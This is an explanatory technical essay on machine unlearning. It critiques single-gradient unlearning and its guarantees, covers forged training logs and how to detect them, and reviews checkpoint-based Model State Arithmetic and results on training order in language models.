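For each order, the corrected and retrained densities are the same noise density centred at two different points. Moving this density changes its value at any point by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Removing $x^*$ from every order that contains it produces each order without it equally often, so averaging over the pairs proves the result.

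Three assumptions carry most of the weight:

- Each mini-batch holds one example. Striking out $x^*$ then leaves an ordinary order of the remaining examples. In larger batches, it leaves a gap. The proof could still cover them, but only if "retraining" includes such gaps. Thudi and colleagues ran their experiments with larger batches and leave that extension to future work.
- The noise has the same distribution for every order, with or without $x^*$. This is nearly true in the one-weight model, where each step shrinks earlier noise by the same factor. In a network, the curvature along the path determines how noise grows, and different orders take different paths. The sensitivity at the start of training makes equal noise especially doubtful there.
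- The correction depends only on the starting weights and the order. The single-gradient rule satisfies this if it uses the gradient at $w_0$, but not if it uses the gradient at the final weights.

Conversely, Thudi and colleagues also bound the verification error using the densities. But their derivation bounds only the distance between the average corrected weights and the average retrained weights. That distance can be zero even if every set of corrected weights differs from its retrained counterpart, because differences in opposite directions cancel.

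### Density is not probability

Thudi and colleagues write that a bound $B$ on the density difference gives a guarantee similar to differential privacy, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = B$. They add that their assumptions about noise prevent a strict guarantee. But $\delta = B$ does not follow from the density bound even if every assumption holds.

The privacy definition compares the probabilities that the final weights fall in some set $R$. A probability is a density added up over a volume, so the bound gives only

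$$\big|\Pr[\text{corrected} \in R] - \Pr[\text{retrained} \in R]\big| \le B \times \text{volume}(R)$$

The volume of $R$ has no upper limit. Suppose a model has one weight, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the correction misses the retrained weight by 10,000. The steepest slope of the noise density is $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, so the corollary's bound is 0.0024. The correct $\delta$ is above 0.999999, because anyone who checks which of the two centres the weight is closer to will be wrong only about three times in ten million. Reading the bound as $\delta$ would wrongly suggest that the two models are almost impossible to tell apart. Measuring the weight in different units would also change the bound without changing any probability.

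The same assumptions do support a valid guarantee if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in every weight. The largest possible difference in probability is then

$$\delta \le \frac{\bar{v}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\frac{\bar{v}}{s}$$

with $\varepsilon = 0$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the average verification error has to be below $0.025s$. Two identical runs of ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, would typically end about $4{,}700s$ apart, because the noise affects every weight. The verification error would have to be roughly 190,000 times smaller than that distance. A correction can therefore pass the checking procedure easily and still be far from this guarantee. The guarantee is so demanding because it protects against an observer who knows exactly which direction in weight space to examine.

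### Membership inference results

Thudi and colleagues also used the privacy risk score, a membership inference measure that estimates how likely it is that an example was in the training data. They trained 27 sets of original, retrained and corrected models with varied settings and compared each corrected model's score on the removed example with its verification error. The correlation was $-0.29$ on CIFAR-10 and $-0.02$ on CIFAR-100. These corrected models came from amnesiac unlearning, so the correlations are not direct evidence about adding back a single gradient.

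They conclude that there is no consistent relation between the two measures. The experiment is too small to establish much. If each correlation used 27 models, the 95% confidence intervals would be about $-0.60$ to 0.10 and $-0.40$ to 0.36, respectively. The comparison also leaves out the retrained model's score, which is the right target even if it is high.

Thudi and colleagues found that single gradient unlearning roughly halved the attack's score in models trained without the SD penalty. This is the most direct evidence that the method changes what an attacker can infer about the example, but the figures don't include the retrained model's score, so the fall could be smaller or larger than retraining would produce. If the attack starts from even odds, a score of 0.5 gives no information about whether the example was in the training set. Since no score can exceed 1, halving it gives 0.5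 or less, and below 0.5 the attack favours the conclusion that the example was absent.

The size of the effect is also surprising, given how small the correction is. The effect may be large because the score sorts examples into bins by their loss, so a slight change can move an example into a bin with a very different score. Measuring the score after moving the weights the same distance in a random direction would show whether the direction of the gradient matters.

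Later results show that aiming for the lowest possible attack success can be misleading. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed half of the airplane images from ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They tested several methods, including gradient ascent, ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set, SCRUB, and their own fine-tuning method, RURK. SCRUB trains a copy to imitate the original model on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. The last column of the table gives the number of fine-tuning epochs needed to bring the forget-set loss back to within 5% of its original level.

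| Model | Error rate on the forget set | Forget images the attack judged unseen | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.1% | Not applicable |
| Retrained | 9.5% | 22.5% | 17 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 0% | 1 |
| Ascent and descent | 14.0% | 18.2% | 1 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 7.1% | More than 30 |
| RURK | 14.6% | 18.2% | More than 30 |

The attack wrongly classified 77.5% of the forget images as training data for a model retrained without them. A correction that brought this figure to zero would have made the corrected model less like the retrained one.

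### Traces that ordinary tests miss

Combining ascent and descent produces a model close to the retrained one on error rate and membership inference, but it relearns the forget set in one epoch, while the retrained model needs 17. Its weights apparently still contain much of what the original model had learned from those images. SCRUB and RURK have the opposite problem, making the images harder to learn than they are for a model that never saw them.

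Hsu and colleagues also looked for traces around each removed image. They add slight random noise to the image 100 times and count how often each model still gives the right label. What they call residual knowledge is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{share of noisy copies that the unlearned model labels correctly}}{\text{share that the retrained model labels correctly}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model classifies slightly altered copies of the image correctly more often than the retrained model does. With changes of about 0.03 to pixel values that range from 0 to 1, over 7% of the forget images in CIFAR-10 showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone left residual knowledge almost as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent pushed the ratio below 1 even on the unchanged images, which suggests that it removed too much.

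Hsu and colleagues tested a method that treats the network as linear in its weights around the trained model. It came close to the retrained model on the standard measures, but its ratio stayed above 1, which they attribute to the higher-order terms the method ignores. They did not test single gradient unlearning, which also drops terms to approximate training to first order.

Their measure lacks the noise baseline that the checking procedure requires. The retrained model scores exactly 1 because Hsu and colleagues compare it with itself, but a second retrained model would not. If one retrained model recognises 50% of the noisy copies of an image and another recognises 80%, the ratio is 1.6 or 0.625, depending on which is in the denominator. These average 1.11, so ratios slightly above 1 are normal even between two models that never saw the image. Part of the 7% may be this ordinary variation.

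Hsu and colleagues also prove that the unlearned and retrained models disagree near the removed examples when inputs have many dimensions. The proof assumes that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, so it does not show that they must disagree there when the correction is accurate.

### Can the weights prove removal to an outsider?

Someone who asked for a deletion usually has no access to the retrained model, and often none to the weights. The company could offer the corrected weights as evidence, or a log of a training run that never used the example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with "Unrolling SGD", argues that neither is sufficient evidence of deletion.

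Such a log lists the weights and the mini-batch at every step. An auditor checks it by repeating each step and confirming that the result is within a small distance of the next weights in the log. Data forging lets a dishonest company present its original weights as the product of training without $x^*$. The company takes the log of its original run and replaces every batch that contains $x^*$ with another that gives nearly the same gradient.

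The one-weight model allows a perfect forgery of the training log. A batch containing 4 and 1 has an average gradient of $w - 2.5$, and so does a batch containing 2 and 3. Replacing the first batch with the second removes the 4 from the log and leaves the weight at every step unchanged.

For networks, large batches make forging easier because averaging over more examples brings the gradients of different batches closer together. If the gradients of single examples have total variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that the gradient of a random batch of $b$ examples lies at least $\epsilon$ from the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\epsilon^2)$. Thudi, Jia and colleagues prove that with large enough batches and unlimited data, forging can succeed at any tolerance above zero. On a small digit classifier, they drew many random batches without $x^*$, chose the one that came closest to reproducing each step,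 and reached errors of about $10^{-6}$ with batches of 1,000.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues conclude that definitions based on closeness in weights are incorrect, because the same weights can come from training with or without the example. Their argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It shows that weights are poor evidence against a dishonest company, but an honest researcher can still fix the starting weights and batch order, which gives verification error a definite target. Definitions based on distributions also still work if they fix how training draws its batches, since a forged log contains batches that someone chose for their gradients. Thudi, Jia and colleagues accept that constraints on the training process can rule out such cases. They are right that, in practice, an outsider has to check the procedure the company carried out and can't rely on the resulting weights.

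### Detecting a forged log

Suliman and colleagues compared forging errors with the normal rounding differences between repeated steps. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the normal differences in two of the three number formats they tested, and about 100 times larger in the least precise. Replacing just one example was easier, especially when the model already fitted that example well. Even then, the errors ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the normal difference over the course of training. A forger has to hide every appearance of the example, including the early ones, when its gradient is usually large.

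The auditor still has to choose a tolerance. On a single GPU, the normal difference for the digit classifier was about $10^{-8}$, which would expose a forgery with an error of $10^{-6}$. But when Suliman and colleagues repeated the steps on a different type of GPU with deterministic settings, honest logs also differed by $10^{-6}$. A tolerance strict enough to catch the forgery would therefore also reject an honest company whose logs came from a different type of GPU, while a looser tolerance might accept the forgery.

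In an earlier reply, Baluta and colleagues avoid this choice by requiring zero error, and they prove that existing forging methods can't achieve it. Suliman and colleagues object that the original hardware is often unavailable. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) weakens that objection, because its scheme let an auditor replicate training runs between any two of three GPU types.

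Perfect forgeries may also be hard to find. Suliman and colleagues show that for fully connected networks, finding one means solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but few have valid pixel values and labels, and the researchers conjecture that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the set of successful forgeries shrinks as a power of the tolerance $\epsilon$, but a forger who knows where to look might still find one easily.

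Other researchers have tried to make the procedure itself verifiable. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation. It defends against two known attacks, one that searches through random batches and one that replaces each removed example with its nearest neighbour in the same class. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead proposes a criterion that an auditor can test statistically, because the retrained model is usually unavailable for comparison.

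Single gradient unlearning is an unusually easy procedure to audit. An auditor who has the starting weights, the original final weights and the example can recompute one gradient and confirm that the company added the right amount. The auditor would still need evidence that training began from those starting weights and that the company now uses the corrected model. Even then, the audit would confirm only that the company applied the formula. The auditor would have to retrain the model to learn whether the correction had helped.

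## Removing data from language models with saved checkpoints

Single gradient unlearning rarely fits the way developers train language models. A later method also estimates how the data changed the weights and subtracts that estimate. It gets the estimate from a short training run on an earlier checkpoint of the model, so it doesn't need a formula for every step of the original training.

### Why the original rule does not fit

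The rule assumes plain SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant. Suppose that on the first step the gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.001 for another. Plain SGD moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both by about the learning rate. Adding back any multiple of the gradient would therefore change the two weights in the wrong proportion.

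The learning rate varies too, typically rising during a warm-up and falling near the end. Training also comes in stages, such as pretraining on general text, instruction tuning, and fine-tuning for safety or mathematics. The optimiser may restart at each stage, as it did when Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models in four stages for *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. The "starting weights" in the rule could then mean the random weights before pretraining or the weights at the start of any later stage. Random weights are a poor choice for a document that the model was trained on after trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), because the gradient there mostly reflects that the model hasn't learned any language yet.

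Amnesiac unlearning would avoid these problems by logging every update, but each update to a model with seven billion weights takes 28 GB at four bytes per weight. Pretraining on four trillion tokens in batches of four million takes a million steps, so the log would fill 28 million GB. MAGIC handles Adam and gave accurate predictions for a fine-tuned model with two billion weights, but it doesn't produce corrected weights.

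Most developers do save a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training, in case a run crashes.

### Model State Arithmetic

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use these checkpoints in a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA). The developer takes a checkpoint $w_c$ from before the model met the forget set $F$, and fine-tunes it on $F$ alone to get new weights $w_F$. The difference between them is an estimate of what the forget set does to a model:

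$$\Delta_F = w_F - w_c$$

The developer then subtracts a scaled copy from the final model:

$$w'' = w_t - \alpha\, \Delta_F$$

If some of the retain set is available, the developer can protect what the model should keep by fine-tuning the checkpoint on a sample of that data in the same way and adding $\beta$ times the resulting change to the final weights. The amount of computation depends on the size of the forget set, not on the length of the original training.

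Single gradient unlearning is a special case. Suppose the forget set is one example $x^*$, the checkpoint is the starting weights $w_0$, and the fine-tuning is a single SGD step with learning rate $\eta'$. Then $\Delta_F = -\eta' \nabla \ell(x^*; w_0)$, and the correction becomes

$$w'' = w_t + \alpha \eta' \nabla \ell(x^*; w_0)$$

Choosing $\alpha\eta' = \eta m / b$ gives the rule that Thudi and colleagues derived. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that Thudi and colleagues had already used gradients from an earlier state of the model. Both methods measure the effect of the data at weights from before the model learned it, where the data's gradient is still large.

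Fine-tuning for several epochs improves on the single gradient in one respect, because the forget set's gradients shrink as the checkpoint learns it, much as they did in the original training. In the one-weight model, when training runs for three epochs on 4, 1 and 2, the 4 changes the final weight by 0.67, but single gradient unlearning removes 1.2. Fine-tuning a checkpoint at 0 on the 4 for three epochs moves it by 1.08. This is closer but still too much, because the fine-tuning leaves out the steps on 1 and 2 that reduced the 4's effect.

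The factor $\alpha$ can make up for this. It would have to be 0.62 after three epochs and 0.32 after ten, so the right value depends on the rest of the training, and there is no formula for it. Some value of $\alpha$ always gives a perfect correction when the model has one weight, but with billions of weights, $\alpha$ can adjust only the length of the correction, not its direction.

Rezaei and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by trial, from values between 0.5 and 3. In one of their main tests, they picked the setting that scored best on 15% of the questions, and the score included how often the answers matched those of a retrained model. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair. But a developer responding to a deletion request has no retrained model to compare with, and may get worse results by having to guess $\alpha$.

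### Why the checkpoint should come before the data

The task vector method, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same subtraction but fine-tunes the finished model instead of a checkpoint. It is still a common baseline, for example in *Replay What Matters* (2026). Rezaei and colleagues suggest that it works less well because the finished model was already trained on the forget set, so the measured change mixes the data's effect with what the model had already learned. Vanishing gradients, which also weaken the final-weight version of single gradient unlearning, probably contribute too.

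The table compares the methods on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights and published checkpoints. The first column gives accuracy on RESTOR, a test that uses false documents, and the other two give results on TOFU, which uses fictional authors.

| Model or method | RESTOR accuracy | TOFU answers that match the retrained model | TOFU answers correct on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
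| Uncorrected | 37.6% | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Retrained | 49.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the data | 47.8% | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 47.6% | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3,691 billion tokens | 47.3% | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens | 46.2% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 45.7% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Task vector | 38.5% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
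| NPO | 34.7% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 36.0% | 0.08 | 0.94 |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set.

MSA lost its advantage over task vectors on the smallest forget set. When two authors were to be removed from Llama-3.2-1B, task vectors matched the retrained model's answers in 40% of cases and MSA in 35% to 38%. With only about 40 questions on the two authors, the difference is one or two answers.

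Earlier checkpoints did not help other methods. When Rezaei and colleagues computed NPO's weight change at an earlier checkpoint of the same small model and applied it to the final weights, the resulting model forgot less faithfully or lost more of its other knowledge.

### Undoing false documents

RESTOR tests whether a method can restore knowledge a model has lost. Researchers fine-tune a model on documents containing false statements about well-known people and things, then ask it 1,051 questions about those subjects. This training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.8% to 44.3%. MSA raised it to 64.0%, the best competing method to 49.2%, and task vectors to 44.5%.

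The 64.0% comes from an unusually easy case. Rezaei and colleagues made the damaged model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only the false documents, so the model that never trained on those documents is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. MSA used that same model as its checkpoint. In effect, the method repeated the harmful training and subtracted the resulting change in weights. If the repeat had been exact, setting $\alpha$ to 1 would have returned the checkpoint, which a developer who has it can use directly.

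Older checkpoints are a better test because they differ from the retrained model. With the Llama checkpoint from before instruction tuning, MSA raised accuracy to 59.4%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. For OLMo, a checkpoint from 3.5 trillion tokens before the false documents recovered about two thirds of the loss, compared with 84% for the checkpoint just before them. The estimate therefore remains useful across a very long stretch of training, at least for this kind of data. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements about familiar subjects change the weights in a distinctive direction that stays similar across checkpoints.

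### Forgetting fictional authors

In TOFU, a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them, 20 in the main test. This is harder than RESTOR because the model learned about the other 180 authors in the same fine-tuning stage, so going back to the checkpoint would remove that knowledge too.

GPT-4o scored each answer by choosing whether it was most similar to the true answer, the retrained model's answer, or one of several false answers. In a check of 200 choices, it agreed with a human 96% of the time. With OLMo, MSA's answers were closest to the retrained model's in 31% to 45% of cases, depending on the checkpoint. The differences between the three latest checkpoints are small enough to be chance. The drop at 500 billion tokens is too large to be chance, and the model also lost much of its knowledge of the other authors.

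This looks like a large failure next to the retrained model's score of 0.99, which apparently comes from comparing that model's answers with themselves. A model that wasn't trained on text about an invented author has to make up its answers, and another retrained model might make up different ones. It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to MSA without knowing how often two retrained models agree.

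With Llama-3.2-1B, the share of answers about the forgotten authors that did not give the true fact was 0.79 to 0.81 after MSA, close to the retrained model's 0.82. But with OLMo, the share of correct answers about the other authors fell from 0.94 to between 0.82 and 0.85 for all but the oldest checkpoint, a loss that retraining would not have caused. The corrected model therefore still differs clearly from a retrained one, even when MSA also uses a sample of the retain set.

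RMU's results show why forgetting alone is a poor measure of unlearning. With both OLMo and Llama-3.1-8B, models treated with RMU gave the true fact less often than those treated with MSA, but they often refused to answer, so their answers rarely resembled the retrained model's. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal could itself reveal that someone had asked for the data to be removed.

A third test, MUSE-Books, removed four of 29 books and included membership inference attacks. One attack scored 1.00 on the uncorrected OLMo model, 0.45 on the retrained model and 0.37 after MSA with the latest checkpoint. With the checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens, the score was 0.04. A score this far below the retrained model's means the correction removed too much, although Rezaei and colleagues count any score below the retrained model's as a full success. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack scored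 0.52 after MSA and 0.51 on the retrained model, which is much better evidence for the method.

### Data followed by more training

In most of these tests, the forget set was among the last data used in training. To test a forget set used earlier, Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the fictional authors and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. The extra training caused a lot of forgetting by itself. The uncorrected model avoided the true facts in 48% of cases, compared with 5% without the web text, and it also forgot much about the authors it was meant to retain.

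MSA still worked. With the instruct checkpoint, saved before training on the author data, the corrected model avoided the true facts in 83% of cases, the same rate as the retrained model, and matched the retrained model's answers in 45%. With a checkpoint saved after the author data but before the web text, the rates were 73% and 37%. When the model was trained on the author data twice, with web text in between, checkpoints from before the first exposure again worked best.

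A developer therefore needs to know when the data first appeared. This may be difficult for personal data, since the same name or address can appear in many documents throughout pretraining. Twenty million tokens is also a short stretch of training. None of these experiments removed a document from the middle of a pretraining run, where its effect on the weights would have influenced training on trillions of later tokens.

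### A limit on methods that see only the final model

Yu and colleagues studied methods that work without a saved checkpoint. They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as gradient ascent does. They ask whether a local method can make a model's predictions match a retrained model's without information about the order in which the model learned its data.

Their proof uses linear regression with more weights than examples. Training has two stages, on datasets $A$ and $B$. Each stage fits its dataset by ridge regression, with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights:

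$$\lVert X w - y \rVert_2^2 + \mu \lVert w - w_{\text{prev}} \rVert_2^2$$

$X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the labels, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. One model trains on $A$ and then $B$, and the other trains in the reverse order. Because the penalty ties each stage to the one before, the two models end at different weights, except in cases that have zero probability with randomly drawn data.

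Both models then go through the same gradient ascent on the forget set. Let $D_s$ be the difference between their weights after $s$ ascent steps, $X_F$ the inputs of the $k$ forget examples, and $\eta$ the step size. The labels cancel when one update is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$D_s = \Big( I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_F^\top X_F \Big)^{s} D_0$$

The matrix stretches every direction that the forget inputs span and leaves the others unchanged. The initial difference almost certainly has a component along the stretched directions, so the difference grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data is at least a constant times $(1+\rho)^{2s}$, where $\rho$ is positive and depends on the forget set, the step size and the initial difference.

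If both models' predictions were within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model's predictions by this measure, they would be within $4\varepsilon$ of each other. If they differ by more than $4\varepsilon$, at least one of the models has failed to match the retrained model to within $\varepsilon$.

This assumes that both orders give the same retrained model, which is true when the forget set is a whole stage and the other stages keep their order. If the forget set is only part of a stage, the retrained models may also differ. But the distance between them is fixed, so exponential growth eventually exceeds it and the conclusion still holds.

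The word "eventually" matters because long gradient ascent ruins a model whatever the training order. In the one-weight model, training on 4, 1, 2 ends at 0.614 and training on 1, 2, 4 ends at 0.661. Without the 4, both orders end at 0.29. One ascent step on the 4, with a step size of 0.1, moves the two models to 0.275 and 0.327, both close to 0.29. After 20 steps they are at $-18.8$ and $-18.5$. The gap between them has grown from 0.05 to 0.32, but each is about 19 away from 0.29. The theorem rules out long gradient ascent, which would be a poor choice anyway, and doesn't settle whether training order matters in the first few steps.

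### Training order in real language models

The experiments address those first few steps. Yu and colleagues took five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, the fictional authors from TOFU, school mathematics, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same retraining target, up to random variation. They then ran one epoch of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) to remove the refusals.

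The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals, so higher numbers mean more forgetting. The learning rate for the two largest models was half that for the others, so the columns are not comparable.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
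| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Data learned last was the hardest to remove, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. For the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely on average across the original wording and 20 rephrasings. The paper reports one exception to the recency effect among the 15 combinations of model and method, but its figures show two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models.

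A likely explanation is that the model fits its most recent data best, because no later stage has disturbed what it learned and the falling learning rate at the end of the stage has let it settle. When the forget set is that recent data, its gradients are small, so methods that rely on gradients at the final weights start slowly. A checkpoint should help most in this case, because little or no later training has altered the data's effect. Most of the MSA tests covered this case.

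Training order affected other abilities too. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% between orders for the 13- and 14-billion-weight models. These figures come from single runs, so some of the variation may be chance. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds only for the smallest Qwen model, where the range for each order was narrow for the first few steps and then widened.

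Training order can also determine whether unlearning removes an idea or only one wording of it. In a smaller experiment, researchers trained a three-billion-weight Llama model on two wordings of a compliant answer to each of 40 unsafe requests, along with a refusal. They then used gradient ascent to remove one wording. This suppressed the other wording too, but only in the two of six possible training orders where the model had learned the removed wording first.

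### How a checkpoint changes the problem

Yu and colleagues conclude that for a model trained in stages, an unlearning method that ignores the training history and uses only forget-set gradients cannot match retraining. This conclusion is broader than their theorem, which covers gradient ascent on a linear model, and their experiments add only two related methods. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use the retain set or prepare for removal during training.

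The final-weight version of single gradient unlearning is one step of gradient ascent, so it belongs to the class they studied. The starting-weight version and MSA do not, because both need weights from earlier in training and so lack the first property. MSA also lacks the second when it adds a change computed from retained data. This makes it possible for both methods to match retraining but doesn't guarantee it.

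Subtracting a fixed vector prevents the exponential divergence. If two models start from the same checkpoint and learn the same data in different orders, MSA can subtract the same vector from both, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it can't bring both to the same target. With the checkpoint at 0 and $\alpha = 1$, the one-weight models at 0.614 and 0.661 move to 0.214 and 0.261, while the target is 0.29. A developer who knows that the second model was trained on the 4 last can do better by using the checkpoint from just before that step, at 0.29. One fine-tuning step on the 4 moves that checkpoint by 0.371, and subtracting 0.371 from 0.661 gives 0.29.

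Nobody appears to have independently replicated either paper. The closest follow-up, *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026), gives a more general reason why the final model may not be enough. For example, a program that learns a threshold by returning the smallest positive example returns 3 whether the positive examples are 3 and 5 or 3 and 9. Deleting the 3 should change the answer to 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. A method that sees only the model and the deleted example gets the same inputs in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

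Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model would have to store to avoid this. For 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible points, the ordinary threshold contains about 10 bits of information about the data. To be able to delete any set of up to 100 examples almost exactly, the model would need to store about 1,000 bits. Their bounds cover simple learners such as thresholds and linear classifiers, and nobody has yet worked out comparable figures for large networks.

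Their analysis excludes checkpoints and training logs because these can supply the missing information. A given checkpoint may not contain it, however. If the program processed the 9 before the 3, a checkpoint saved between the two has a threshold of 9, which is the right answer once the 3 is deleted. If it processed the 3 first, no checkpoint saved before the 3 contains the 9.
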